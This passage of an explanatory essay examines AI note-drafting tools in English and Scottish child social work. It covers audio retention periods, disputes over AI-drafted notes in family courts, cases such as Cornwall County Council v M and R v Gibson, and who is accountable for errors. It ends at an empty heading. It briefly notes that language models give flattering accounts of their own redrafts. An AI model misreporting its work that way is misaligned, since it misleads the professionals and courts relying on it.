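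That is a good reason to think a court can manage without audio, but it is less convincing about the note itself. If Ms K's social worker had misheard her and written the sentence by hand, a barrister could ask the social worker what she heard, where she was standing and what the baby was doing, and the answers might expose the mistake. A social worker who only approved the tool's sentence may not remember enough to answer.

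The error is also hard to spot because it is written fluently. Judges are used to finding weak points in human notes, such as an illegible line or a time that doesn't fit. In *Re A*, the problem was noticeable because the two versions of the telephone call contradicted each other. A language model removes such signs when it writes a summary, and a later document based on that summary will agree with it.

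Handwritten notes are not safer overall, but a court can judge them by judging their author.

### Parents' own recordings

Ms K might have left her phone recording on the worktop. Parents who record social workers may distrust the notes or not want to wait for them, according to the Family Justice Council's 2025 guidance, and some have found it hard to get mistakes corrected in the past. These reasons existed before AI tools, but parents have a further reason to record if they learn that software drafts the notes and the local council then deletes the audio.

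Some parents have been right to make recordings. In *Medway Council v A* (2015), which the guidance discusses, a mother with a learning disability secretly recorded her foster carer being hostile and racially abusive towards her. The council had relied on the foster carer's allegations about the mother. Suesspicious Minds quotes the judge's concern about the foster carer's notes, whose first version had no entries for almost four weeks. In another case, the judge was satisfied from a recording of a psychologist's meeting that the psychologist had significantly misquoted a mother. In a third, a social worker said that a father had been aggressive at a contact meeting, but the judge found that this was "not borne out" by the parents' recording, according to Community Care's *Council to investigate social worker criticised by judge in care proceedings*.

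These examples show that judges will reject a professional's version when they can hear the conversation themselves. They don't show how often professionals' notes are wrong, because people have little reason to write about a recording that confirms the social worker's account.

The guidance expects a parent to raise a recording early, so Ms K could not simply play hers at the final hearing. She would also be expected to explain how and why she made it, whether she has edited it and which disputed issue it concerns. The judge first asks whether the recording would be relevant even if it showed everything the parent claims. If so, the judge considers whether it is genuine and complete, and may want an independent transcript. Ms K should therefore keep the whole file and not just the useful 30 seconds. If the council disputes that the recording is genuine, the court may need a forensic expert,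 which would add expense and delay. *AI, deepfakes and covert recordings in family proceedings* (2025), an article by the law firm Hill Dickinson, warns that people can now fabricate entire conversations, so a court cannot assume that audio is authentic.

A family court may admit a secret recording even if the parent broke the law in making it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told the Family Justice Council that data protection law covers recordings a family makes at home with a social worker present. The Council strongly discourages parents from secretly recording children. In one such case, the judge learned nothing useful from the recordings, and the father had to pay £1,500 for transcription and £9,240 towards the mother's costs.

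The Council would prefer professionals to agree to open recording where trust has broken down or accuracy is especially important, such as when a parent explains how a child was seriously injured. It does not want every meeting recorded. Audio misses gestures, so a social worker may need to say aloud that a parent is shaking her head. Social workers would still need to write notes, partly so that colleagues don't have to listen to whole meetings, and partly because a note made at the time can show whether someone has rearranged a recording.

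Some parents also use transcription tools that keep no audio. One, who commented under Community Care's article about the guidance, has a device that transcribes everything it picks up. If Ms K had used one, the judge would have two machine-made accounts of the visit and no recording to check either against.

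## Should the original audio be kept, and for how long?

A family court can listen to a council's recording only if the council still has it, which depends mainly on a setting the council chooses. Lefley's figure of 30 days is correct for some councils, but it isn't a standard built into the tools. Beam's *Data processing and protection*, a help page for staff who use Magic Notes, explains that each client organisation has its own retention policy and that the company "typically" deletes data after two months.

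Lefley thought it unrealistic to wait for suppliers to redesign their tools, but a council that wants to keep audio for longer only needs to change a setting in the tool it already has.

### What councils do now

Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy and Magic Notes*, an October 2025 notice covering children's and adult services, matches Lefley's description, with a limit of 30 days. For adult social care, Camden Council and Harrow Council's *Magic Notes Privacy Notice* both give one month. Herefordshire Council allows 50 days, and in Scotland, Argyll and Bute Council's *Beam Notes* allows up to 60. (Cornwall Council's *Privacy Notice* explains that Beam Notes is the new name for Magic Notes.) Bedford Borough Council's *Data Protection Privacy Statement*, which dates from May 2026 and also covers children's services, sets a limit of 90 days.

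Conwy County Borough Council's privacy notice also sets a 90-day maximum, but the council's *Magic Notes Overview*, written for families, gives about eight weeks. A parent there could easily misjudge how long they have to ask for a recording.

Copilot recordings can be deleted sooner. North Ayrshire Council, which stores them in its own Microsoft 365 system, deletes them after 21 days unless they form part of formal minutes. It deletes the prompts and Copilot's responses after seven days, so it may lose the instruction that produced a draft, and Copilot's original draft, two weeks before it deletes the audio. None of these notices covers Minute, the government's tool.

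The raw transcript is not usually kept longer than the recording. Buckinghamshire and Bedford apply the same time limit to both, and Conwy's supplier holds both until the retention period ends. After that, only what the social worker copied into the case system remains.

Staff can also shorten the period by deleting a Note (the tool's file for one conversation). According to Beam's *What happens to deleted Notes*, they can do this at any time, and the company can restore the Note only within the council's retention period. In the last seven days of that period, a warning appears beside the Note's title, and moving the Note to a folder doesn't prevent its deletion. By default, only the person who made the recording can open the Note, so if that person has left or is on leave, probably nobody at the council will see the warning.

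### When would Ms K find out?

The law sets a 26-week limit for care proceedings, but courts have never met it nationally since it began in 2014, as New Law Journal (2025) reported from a National Audit Office study. *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives an average of 36 weeks for cases that finished between October and December 2025. Cafcass's average for England in 2025–26 was 38 weeks, according to TBI Law's *How Long Do Care Proceedings Take?*

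These periods start when the council applies to the court, which may be months after the conversation in dispute. The table shows the timeline for the imaginary visit to Ms K if the council applies on 15 June.

| Date | Days after the visit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0 | The social worker records the visit |
| 24 March | 21 | North Ayrshire Council would delete a Copilot recording |
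| 2 April | 30 | Buckinghamshire Council would delete the audio and transcript |
| 22 April | 50 | Herefordshire Council would delete its data |
| Late April | About 55 | A social worker writes the assessment |
| 2 May | 60 | Argyll and Bute Council's maximum ends |
| 1 June | 90 | Bedford Borough Council's maximum ends |
| 15 June | 104 | The council applies, and Ms K reads the sentence in the court papers |
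| 14 December | 286 | The 26-week limit expires |
| 22 February | 356 | The case ends, if it takes 36 weeks |
| 8 March | 370 | The case ends, if it takes 38 weeks |

Even the longest setting in the table would delete the audio two weeks before Ms K saw the sentence. Lefley overstated how uniform the deletion period is, but her conclusion holds for this case under every setting. A fixed retention period would have to last about a year to cover an average case from the visit to the final hearing, and some cases take much longer. In December 2024, more than 4,000 children were in family proceedings that had lasted nearly two years or more, although that figure includes disputes between parents as well as care cases.

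### What keeping the audio would achieve

People who can replay a conversation can correct mistakes, even those made with confidence. Harrington described a case in which the police believed two people on a recording were discussing quantities of drugs. An expert's independent transcript showed they were talking about how much weight they could lift in the gym. Without the audio, the police version would have been hard to overturn, because it made sense and fitted what investigators expected.

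Original material can also help a court identify the accurate parts of an unreliable document. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the criminal case of *R v Gibson*, in which a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep. The sentencing judge relied only on a few facts that the victim had given in the interview, including that the attacker wore a balaclava. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but accepted that Copilot had not invented those facts, so the appeal failed on that point. If only Copilot's statement had survived, the court would have found it much harder to separate the victim's account from the embellishment.

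Keeping the audio would protect social workers too. A parent who threatened a worker, or who did speak of suicide, would find it harder to blame the note on a software error. Councils could also use the audio to measure errors, for example by having a manager check 50 recordings a month against the finished notes. This would work even with a short retention period if the manager picked the sample promptly.

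The government has commissioned research on whether AI could transcribe court hearings, and Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, has asked for the same safeguard there. He told Today's Family Lawyer that the audio should be kept so that people can check accuracy.

### The police and Crown Prosecution Service procedure

Lefley took the police and prosecutors' approach to audio from their joint operating procedure, but her account in Legal Futures gives no minimum period for keeping the audio. The approach fits a much older police duty. The *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 Code of Practice under Part II*, an early version of the disclosure code, required officers to "record, retain and reveal" relevant material to the prosecutor. The revised *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* expressly includes material that investigators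 generate themselves, such as interview records. No equivalent code obliges social workers to keep the recording behind a visit note.

Criminal barristers described how they use recordings in the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). Harpreet Sandhu KC said that recordings are routinely available. Sam Skinner KC said that he and his colleagues "never" rely on summaries, because it is difficult to condense a large amount of evidence and harder still to do it neutrally. They read the word-for-word transcript while listening to the recording, overnight if necessary. If one barrister can make out a word that the transcriber marked "inaudible", the two sides can agree an amendment. In a care case where only the edited summary survives, the lawyers have no transcript or recording to check it against.

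However, Fiona Rutherford, chief executive of JUSTICE, told the committee that prosecutors in magistrates' courts may have 15 cases to prepare and cannot work this way. *For the Record*, a research project on police interviews, found that once a transcript exists, people generally rely heavily on it instead of the audio. This finding suggests a limit to what keeping the audio can achieve, since a recording helps only if somebody listens to it.

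The two kinds of recording also serve different purposes. A police interview is formal and held partly to produce evidence, and police caution the suspect before it starts. A home visit is mostly to find out how a family is and whether it needs help. Children or neighbours may come in, and most visits never lead to a court case. It would not be sensible to apply the criminal rule to every chat with a child about school, but the reason for the rule applies to a social worker's note once the council relies on it to prove what a parent said.

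### Data protection law

UK data protection law limits personal data to what an organisation needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). Neither principle sets a fixed time limit. Argyll and Bute Council cites data minimisation as its reason for deleting recordings within 60 days. It does not treat them as part of the permanent case record, but it keeps child protection register records until 100 years after the child's birth. An error in the written record could therefore remain for most of a century after the council deletes the recording, which is the best means of correcting it.

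How long a council can justify keeping the audio depends on why it made the recording. If the only purpose was to draft a note, that purpose ends when the social worker approves the draft. But Beam's *Talking to clients/service users* suggests that staff tell families, "The only reason we record is to make sure your notes are accurate." If that is the purpose, there is a good argument that it continues until the family has had a chance to check the note. The accuracy principle in data protection law also supports keeping the audio for a reasonable time so that the note can be checked. Councils would find it harder to justify keeping every recording indefinitely, since they would need almost none of them.

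A parent can ask the council for a copy of the recording, but the council normally has a month to reply, by which time a 30-day setting may have deleted the file. Erasing data to frustrate such a request is an offence, though an organisation has a defence if the data would have been deleted anyway. A parent who disputes a note should therefore ask the council to preserve the audio as well as supply it. The law allows people to require an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim, even when the organisation no longer needs it. Few parents will know this before the file is deleted, especially if they do not yet have a solicitor.

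### Consent, children and candour

Buckinghamshire relies on explicit consent to record, and its staff do not use the tool if anyone at the meeting objects at the start. Bedford relies mainly on its public duties but also asks for consent to the audio. Conwy lets families stop the recording partway through. All three still let social workers take notes in the usual way.

Consent is a rather weak basis when the organisation asking for it can apply to remove the person's children. A mother under investigation may worry that refusing will make her look as if she is hiding something, even if the council promises in its notice that refusing won't affect her. Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that families in Dumfries and Galloway were encouraged by the tool and that very few had expressed serious concern. But families who fear the service are probably the least likely to complain to it.

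Keeping a recording of a visit is more intrusive than keeping a typed account of it, because the recording can include a frightened child's voice and whatever somebody shouts from the next room. Morgan compared the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist built in and said that his council was not collecting different types of data. The finished notes do serve the same purpose as before, but a Dictaphone recorded the social worker describing the visit afterwards, while the tool can record the family itself.

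Keeping the audio for longer could increase the unease that social workers have noticed in children with bad memories of police interviews. A child who describes being hit by her father might reasonably ask who will hear the recording. The father is usually a party in care proceedings, so he may hear it unless the judge restricts access. A mother describing her partner's violence faces the same problem. Either of them may say less once they know this, and the social worker would then have an accurate record of an incomplete account. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the risk is a serious argument against recording some conversations at all, and against promising families that nobody else will ever listen.

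Longer retention would also make some of the current wording for families misleading. Beam suggests telling them that recordings "are permanently deleted after a short period of time". A council that started keeping audio for a year would have to change that wording, and some people who now agree to be recorded might refuse.

### Disk space and the real costs

Storage is cheap because speech doesn't need a high-quality recording. At 64 kilobits a second, an hour takes up:

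64,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 28.8 million bytes, or 28.8 MB

A council would have enough disk space to keep all its audio, though it might reasonably object to doing so for other reasons. Suppose it has 300 social workers who each record five hours a week for 46 weeks a year. They would produce 69,000 hours of audio a year, or about 2 TB, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Two backup copies would bring the total to 6 TB.

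A better objection is that a breach could expose a large amount of private conversation. At the same rate of recording, a council would hold about 5,700 hours under a 30-day rule, 17,000 hours under a 90-day rule and 69,000 hours if it kept everything for a year. Outside companies also handle the audio. Some Beam staff can open recordings to manage accounts, after criminal record checks, and Beam's desktop app captures sound through a subcontractor, Recall.ai. Beam says Recall.ai usually deletes the data within seconds and has a seven-day limit. Stolen summaries would already reveal a great deal about a council's families, and a stolen year of audio would also include their voices.

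Staff time would probably cost more than storage. Forty hours of recordings of a family would take up little more than 1 GB, but if the lawyers for the council, the mother, the father and the child each listened to all of it, they would spend 160 hours in total. Before that, somebody at the council might have to remove a new address, a neighbour's medical history or the name of a person who reported a concern. The police and prosecutors already have to do this kind of work, and *Joint Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) & Police Principles for Redaction* (2021), which the CPS agreed with the National Police Chiefs' Council, covers audio and video as well as documents. Sandhu told the Lords committee that editing a recording is labour-intensive, whereas lawyers can quickly cut a passage from a transcript.

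Expert transcription is slower still. According to Harrington, a specialist can take 60 to 100 times the length of an unclear recording to transcribe it, and the whole process usually lasts weeks or months. Thirty seconds of audio from Ms K's kitchen would take 30 to 50 minutes to transcribe, plus preparation and a report. An hour-long visit could take 100 hours. Courts could limit the work by asking the parties to identify the disputed passage, as they already expect of parents who produce their own recordings. Otherwise, transcribing audio to resolve one dispute might delay the decision about where a child will live.

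### Four retention rules

A council could delete the audio as soon as the social worker approves the note. This gives families the most privacy and may be enough for routine conversations. But it also makes the social worker's check final, because nobody can later compare the note with the audio to find errors the worker missed.

The second possibility is to keep the audio until the family has checked the note. Ms K would see the sentence in March and object, and a manager could replay the half-minute of audio before anybody copied the sentence into an assessment. This would correct the record for every later reader, at little cost. A period of 60 or 90 days would be more realistic than 30, since some parents will need an interpreter or help with reading. A council should not treat silence as agreement, especially when the parent may not have opened the letter.

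But social workers can't always show a family the note. If a child has described abuse by a parent, sending that parent a summary could put the child in danger. Exact wording is also most likely to matter in court for these conversations, so the council needs another way to preserve it.

A council could keep audio once court proceedings are likely. In larger civil cases, lawyers must already tell their clients to preserve relevant documents once the parties contemplate going to court, including electronic documents that would routinely be deleted. Those rules do not govern care proceedings, and a council that adopted the same approach would find it hard to decide when to start. If Ms K's council waited until it decided to apply in June, every recording of the March visit would have been deleted. If it started when it opened its section 47 enquiries, it would have the audio from the first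 day. But most such enquiries never lead to a care application, so starting then would preserve many recordings that no court needs.

Finally, a council could keep every recording for the life of the case. That would cover late disputes and appeals, but it would create the largest archive of the four options and give children the most reason to worry about who might listen later.

| Rule | Would Ms K's audio exist in June? | Main weakness |
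|---|---|---|
| Delete after approval | No | The social worker's check is final |
| Keep until the family has checked the note | Yes, if she objected and the council then held the file | Some notes are unsafe to share |
| Keep when proceedings are likely | Yes, if the section 47 enquiries triggered it | The council may act too late |
| Keep for the life of the case | Yes | Most private material at risk |

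A combination of the second and third rules looks best. The council would give the family the note within the first week or so, where that was safe, and delete routine recordings after 60 or 90 days. An objection, or the start of section 47 enquiries, would stop the deletion until the parties had resolved the dispute, or until the proceedings and any appeal had finished. Beam's tool deletes Notes whatever folder they are in, so the council would need either a reliable way to export the audio or a new feature from the supplier. Somebody other than the social worker who made the recording should be able to preserve it, since that worker's account may be in dispute.

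If the council closed its enquiries without going to court, it would eventually delete the audio but keep the note. Two years later, after another referral, a new social worker might find the old note and cite it as part of the family's history. The file should record whether the family saw the note and agreed with it, and when the council deleted the audio, so that the new worker does not mistake an unchecked sentence for an agreed one.

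## What have family judges said so far about AI in social work evidence?

By early December 2026, no published judgment was known in which a parent like Ms K disputed a note drafted by an AI transcription tool. The closest case is *Cornwall County Council v M* [2026] EWFC 306, in which an independent social worker's reports to the court contained leftover comments from Microsoft's Copilot. Judges have said much more about people citing legal cases invented by AI, a mistake that is far easier to check.

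### *Cornwall County Council v M*

His Honour Judge Flexman, sitting as a High Court judge, heard the Cornwall case in September 2026. The court had made findings of abuse in April, so this hearing was about where the three children should live, including whether relatives abroad could bring them up, as the father wanted.

The independent social worker, Henrietta Coker, submitted five parenting and kinship assessments, some of them updates to earlier ones. A kinship assessment considers whether relatives or friends could care for a child, the outcome the father hoped for. The Transparency Project points out that expert assessments like these add delay and expense, and that courts usually give their conclusions considerable weight compared with those of the council's social workers and Cafcass. A judge therefore has good reason to want to know how the expert wrote them.

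Coker's first assessment did not mention AI. In the second, she said in response to questions that she had used Copilot in a limited way and not as part of her professional analysis. She said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. But her later reports contained comments about the drafting. According to one comment, the new version was "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". According to another, the wording "keeps the tone balanced and analytical" while highlighting what had changed since the earlier assessment.

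Chatbots often add a comment like this to a redraft to tell the user what has changed, and the user is supposed to leave it out when copying the text. Here the comments ended up in a report to the court, and The Transparency Project inferred that Coker had not reviewed the text. That seems right, since anyone who read it attentively would have noticed them.

It is less clear how much Copilot contributed to the analysis. Halving a passage means choosing what to leave out, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. According to the first comment, the new version also separates facts, analysis and recommendation, so Copilot may have reorganised the argument. But language models' descriptions of their own work tend to be flattering, and Coker could have written all the analysis herself before asking for a shorter version. Her prompts would be better evidence than the comments, and would also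 show whether she had asked for text that could withstand cross-examination or Copilot had listed that as an advantage without being asked.

Coker gave her assurance in the second assessment, and the comments appeared in later ones. A statement about AI use is therefore little guide to documents the expert has not yet written, so a court that wants such statements should ask for one with every report, including short updates.

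Flexman mentioned no problems with the reports from the council, Cafcass or the psychologist, Dr Lindsey Williams. The doubts about AI concerned an outside expert, whereas JUSTICE's warning was mainly about councils' own social workers.

### What Flexman accepted

Flexman distinguished between using Copilot as an aid and submitting text that nobody appeared to have checked. In paragraph 34 he said he saw "no significant issue" insofar as Coker used it to transcribe her conversations and help with grammar and spelling. He described Copilot as "a closed secure AI tool" with "no risk of publication". He considered using it to improve language and presentation low-risk, and said this seemed to be within acceptable practice.

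Paragraph 34 would not much help a council's barrister answer a parent who objects to an AI-drafted note. Flexman's reasons were about confidentiality and presentation, and a tool that keeps a family's details secure can still mishear what the mother says. The Transparency Project called the case "a different problem" from the one JUSTICE had raised. Its account does not describe anyone denying words that Coker had attributed to them, or any dispute about a missing recording, so paragraph 34 should not be treated as a ruling on invented speech or deleted audio.

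The description of Copilot as closed and secure may not apply to every version. Microsoft sells Copilot to organisations with protections for their data, but also offers it to the general public. An expert who works alone may not have the same version or settings as a large council.

Improving the language can also be risky. If a social worker asked Copilot to improve the style of Ms K's file, it could easily change "reported thoughts" to "disclosed suicidal ideation", as her assessment did. Correcting spelling carries little of this risk, but rewording or shortening an account of what somebody said is riskier because the meaning may depend on a word that looks untidy or unnecessary.

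The same month, the Court of Appeal dealt with a much worse use of Copilot in the criminal case of *R v Gibson*. Dolan and Hill reported that a police officer had used it to write a victim's statement, asking for one that "meets the higher harm category for sentencing". The judges said that the police should never produce witness statements like this, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report.

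The two decisions are compatible. Flexman accepted help with presenting a professional's work, while the officer in *Gibson* had told Copilot to write something that would increase the sentence. The comment about withstanding cross-examination falls somewhere between the two. Careful experts write with cross-examination in mind, and separating facts from opinions is fine. But cross-examination is meant to expose weaknesses in an opinion, so the court loses useful information if a tool hides a weakness that the expert would have admitted.

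### What the case adds to JUSTICE's warning

*Cornwall* gives some support to Lefley's argument about human review. Suppliers and councils depend on a professional reading the draft before anyone else relies on it. Coker was a specialist writing for a judge, had already faced questions about AI, and had told the court she reviewed her work. Yet text she had apparently not reviewed reached the court. A council social worker who approves a routine visit note at the end of the day has less reason to expect such scrutiny.

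This is one expert's work in one case, so it does not show how often review fails. The comments were also much easier to notice than a plausible false sentence about the family would have been. They do not show whether Coker's reports also contained mistakes about what people had told her. Checking that would require comparing the reports with her recordings or notes.

### The rules for experts and for council social workers

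Flexman began his discussion of AI with Practice Direction 25B, the court rules on experts in family cases. An expert's duty to the court takes priority over any obligation to the people who gave the instructions. Paragraph 9.1 lists what the expert's report must contain, including the expert's qualifications, the material behind the opinion and a statement of truth. Under paragraph 9.1(c), the expert must also disclose the involvement of others, such as an assistant who carried out an interview or test.

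Flexman said that this requirement could apply to AI as well as to people. That reading is sensible, because in both cases the court needs to know whose work it is relying on, but it is not obvious. A tool that transcribes an interview has not conducted it, and spellcheckers have always been able to change reports without anyone thinking they needed a mention. The case for disclosure is strongest when the tool summarises an interview or rewrites the analysis, because it then affects what the judge learns.

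A useful disclosure would be specific. An expert assessing Ms K might disclose using Copilot to record two interviews and shorten the family history, and explain that she checked the quotations against the audio and wrote the analysis herself. Ms K's solicitor would then know to compare the shortened history with the original and to ask the expert to keep the audio. A statement that the expert had "used AI in a limited way" would give the solicitor almost nothing to follow up.

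Even a full disclosure by the expert would not cover the council's visit note of 3 March. She would list the note among the documents she had read, but she might not know that a tool had drafted it.

Flexman also discussed guidance on AI that the Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, published in January 2026. It lists possible uses of AI, starting with self-education, such as asking for an explanation of a technical concept related to the case. That is fairly safe if the expert checks the explanation and forms her own opinion. Using AI to condense her account of a family carries a different risk, because anything left out may never reach the judge. The guidance doesn't have the force of a court rule, but a barrister could ask an expert why she departed from it.

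The third authority was *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with lawyers who had put false citations before the courts. The President of the King's Bench Division, Dame Victoria Sharp, said that the use of AI needed "an appropriate degree of oversight" and a regulatory framework that upheld professional and ethical standards. Her ruling was about lawyers' duties, and although the principle suits social workers equally well, it doesn't cover how they should check a note or whether they should disclose that a tool wrote it.

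Council social workers are not experts under these rules. In children's cases, the legal definition of expert evidence excludes evidence from the children's guardian and evidence that council staff give as part of their job when the council is a party to the case. *Use of experts in family law report*, an older study, likewise distinguishes independent social workers from local authority social workers, who "provide routine evidence".

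| Authority | Independent social worker | Council social worker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Direction 25B | Binding, and on Flexman's reading could require disclosure of AI | Does not apply |
| Academy of Experts guidance | Good practice, without the force of a court rule | Written for expert witnesses |
| *Ayinde* | General principle of oversight, from a case about lawyers | The same general principle |

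If Copilot drafts the same paragraph for an expert's report and for a council social worker's statement, the expert may have to disclose this. The social worker has to declare that the contents are true, but the practice direction places no equivalent duty on her to explain how she produced them. This difference is rather odd, because the council's notes are usually the earlier source and the expert often relies on them.

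Judges can deal with this in individual cases. If Ms K disputes the note, her solicitor can ask the judge to order the council to state whether a tool drafted it, who reviewed it and when, and which earlier versions survive. But the solicitor has to think to ask. Requiring the council to provide this information with its evidence would also help parents who do not know that their social worker uses such a tool. Social workers' professional duties to their regulator do not give parents this information at the start of a case.

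### Invented law in *Re A, B, C, D*

In *Re A, B, C, D* (Howard, 2026), the Bournemouth case about four children in a residential assessment unit with their mother, the person who used AI was Layla Parsons, a friend of the mother, not a social worker. Parsons had offered to care for the children and represented herself in court. She was an unregistered barrister, meaning she had qualified but was not authorised to practise.

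Parsons was asking for the third time in four months to become a party to the case. She used a well-known public AI tool to help write her skeleton argument, a written outline of her legal argument. Recorder Howard, the part-time judge who heard the case in January 2026, could not find some of the cases she cited and asked the lawyers to check. They agreed that four of the citations, or the legal points attributed to them, were wrong. Howard let the lawyers tell Parsons about the problem before she joined the hearing, so that questions about it would not surprise her.

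Parsons apologised immediately and said she had not known the tool could produce incorrect information. Howard accepted that she had not intended to mislead the court and saw "no problem" with using such a tool if the user kept the case confidential. Her mistake was not checking the citations. Howard named her in the judgment mainly because she had offered legal services to the public and, in the judge's view, still did not understand how serious the mistake was.

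The false citations did not determine where the children would live. At the hearing Parsons no longer sought to become a party, and she later withdrew her offer to care for the children. All the parties who took a position agreed that the mother and children should stay longer in the unit, and Howard approved this based on the unit's report. Parsons disputed the accuracy of an earlier assessment of her as a carer, but the judgment contains no suggestion that AI had written it.

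Howard quoted the Court of Appeal's decision in *Re D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025), another case about AI and legal argument. A mother without a lawyer had used AI to prepare an argument about whether a judge should step down from her case. The barrister Lisa Edmunds said the document cited some cases appropriately, misapplied others and included some that did not exist. Lord Justice Baker found it understandable that people in the mother's position would turn to AI, but said that all parties had a duty to make sure the cases they cited were genuine and supported their arguments. That duty also applies to a council's legal arguments, but not to a social worker's account of a conversation.

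These cases offer little reassurance that false notes would be caught. Law reports are public, so a lawyer can check a suspicious citation in minutes, and a judge who knows the area may spot a false one without looking it up. Neither has a similar source for checking a note of what Ms K said in her kitchen.

Another part of Howard's judgment matters more to a parent whose records contain a false note. After withdrawing, Parsons asked for her personal data to be removed from the court bundle. Howard refused, partly because later assessments might need the information and partly because the children had a right to see their records and understand their life story. Howard relied on exemptions that limit several data protection rights in court proceedings, including the rights to have data erased or corrected.

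Ms K might face the same difficulty once the false sentence is in the bundle. She could ask the council to correct its own file, but in court she would probably have to challenge the sentence as evidence. Parsons wanted private information removed and had not proved it false, so a judge might respond differently to a proven error. But the court might still prefer to keep the original document and attach a correction, since later readers may need to know what the professionals relied on.

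### Has any court decided a dispute over an AI-drafted note?

In *Artificial intelligence and the Family Courts*, Bath and Farthing (2026) counted three reported family cases about AI by February 2026, all involving people without lawyers. In a later case, the High Court considered Staffordshire County Council's decision to place a boy with his aunt. Local Government Lawyer reported that Mr Justice Kimblin was worried that AI had contributed to a written argument that omitted the key authorities, though he accepted that his concern "may be ill-founded". His concern was again about legal argument, not the council's records.

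One family judge has used AI herself. In *Re B* [2026] EWFC 107 (B), Her Honour Judge Hesford used a secure version of Copilot for judges to turn her judgment into plain bullet-point summaries for parents with learning difficulties, according to the blog post *AI in the family courts* by julia507. The Transparency Project reported that all the advocates found the summaries "immensely useful". Her full judgment was still available, so anyone could check the summaries against it. A summary of a home visit is riskier, because the council may have deleted both the recording and the transcript.

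Wider counts show that much of the courts' experience with AI concerns legal research. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. None of the cases that Bot Mutiny describes from that search involved a social work note.

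No judgment on a disputed AI-drafted note has surfaced. This may be because family courts hear care cases in private and publish only some of their judgments, so an unpublished decision could already exist. A parent may also not know that a tool drafted the note. If Ms K told the court only that her social worker had got it wrong, the judge might describe an ordinary disagreement between two people and never mention AI. Bot Mutiny similarly notes that the Bureau's count cannot include AI use that no judge noticed.

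Timing may partly explain why judges have said little so far. Magic Notes had reached 85 councils by February 2025, and an average care case ends about a year after a visit like the one to Ms K. A dispute about a note from autumn 2025 might therefore only now be reaching a final hearing, and any published judgment would come later.

Serious errors may also be rare, or social workers may catch nearly all of them before the notes reach a court. That would explain the lack of judgments as well as the other explanations do. Whenever a parent disputes a social worker's account of a conversation, lawyers could help to establish which explanation is right by asking whether an AI tool drafted the note.

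## Who answers for an error, and what rules exist or are proposed?

Suppose Ms K's solicitor shows that the tool invented the sentence about suicidal thoughts. The social worker approved that sentence, her manager supervised the work, and the council bought the tool and chose its settings. One company sold the tool, and another made the language model that generated the sentence. Ms K can complain directly about the social worker, the manager and the council. The companies mostly owe their duties to their customers, so she would have to reach them through the council.

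The social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study assumed full responsibility for the tools, according to *AI transcription in social work records*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson. However, *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, which reports research commissioned in 2025 by the profession's regulator, Social Work England, found that it was not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's maker was accountable for what a tool produced.

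### The social worker and her manager

Standard 3 of Social Work England's professional standards makes social workers accountable for the quality of their practice and decisions. It requires them to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records that document how they reached those decisions, and it makes no exception for text written by software.

A manager who is a registered social worker has to meet the same standards. If the manager kept adding visits until nobody had time to check the drafts, Ms K could reasonably complain about that too. A manager from another background answers mainly to the council.

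Ms K can raise a concern with Social Work England, which can warn a social worker, restrict her practice, suspend her or remove her from the register. (Social workers in Wales register with a separate body, Social Care Wales.) But Social Work England's job is to decide whether someone is fit to practise, so it can't correct the council's file or reopen a decision about the children. It would probably take no action over one honest mistake, but it might well act if the social worker routinely approved notes without reading them, or told a judge she had checked a draft when she hadn't.

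The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccuracies that start in the tool, Professional Social Work Magazine reported. That seems hard on someone who did not choose the tool or its deletion date and may have had little training. In Social Work England's research, 86% of the social workers who had graduated in the past five years said their course had not specifically prepared them to use AI in practice.

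The social worker was present for the conversation, unlike the people who bought the software, so it makes sense for her to answer for the note's account of what she heard. But she has no control over how often the tool invents things, and little control over how much time she has to check its output. The council is responsible for both. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, made a similar point in the Department of Health and Social Care's November press release: "Organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use."

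### The council

The council's duties are the most useful to Ms K. Under data protection law, the council is the controller, which means it decides why and how to use personal data. It must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. She can ask the council to correct the sentence free of charge, and it normally has a month to respond.

The visit note reports something Ms K said, and that report is either true or false. The threshold document's claim that her mental health puts the children at risk is an opinion, and a council's record of an opinion can be accurate even if the opinion turns out to be mistaken. Ms K should therefore ask the council to correct the note and every document that repeats it, and then to reconsider any opinion based on it.

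If the council agrees, it has to tell everyone it sent the false information to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This could help if a GP or school already has the assessment. If the audio is gone and the council can't tell who is right, it may refuse to remove the sentence, but she can ask it to add her account to the file so later readers know she disputes it.

She can complain about a refusal to the Information Commissioner's Office, or ask a court to order a correction and award compensation, including for distress. These rights are more limited once the material is in a court bundle, as Layla Parsons found in *Re A, B, C, D*.

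A complaint can cover things that a correction can't, such as poor training or a failure to show Ms K the note. English councils must follow a statutory procedure for complaints about many children's services. It begins with an attempt to resolve the matter locally and can lead to an independent investigation and a review panel. Complaints about child protection enquiries often go through the council's ordinary procedure instead. If Ms K is still dissatisfied, she can go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, or to the Public Services Ombudsman if she lives in Wales. An ombudsman can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in procedure, but cannot investigate what happened in court.

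Councils may also pause a complaint while a judge considers the same facts. A complaint or a request for correction would have been most useful in March. By June, Ms K's best remedy is probably to dispute the error in the care proceedings, where she has a lawyer and the council has the burden of proof. If it led to an unjustified separation from her children, she might also be able to claim damages under the Human Rights Act.

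### The supplier and the maker of the model

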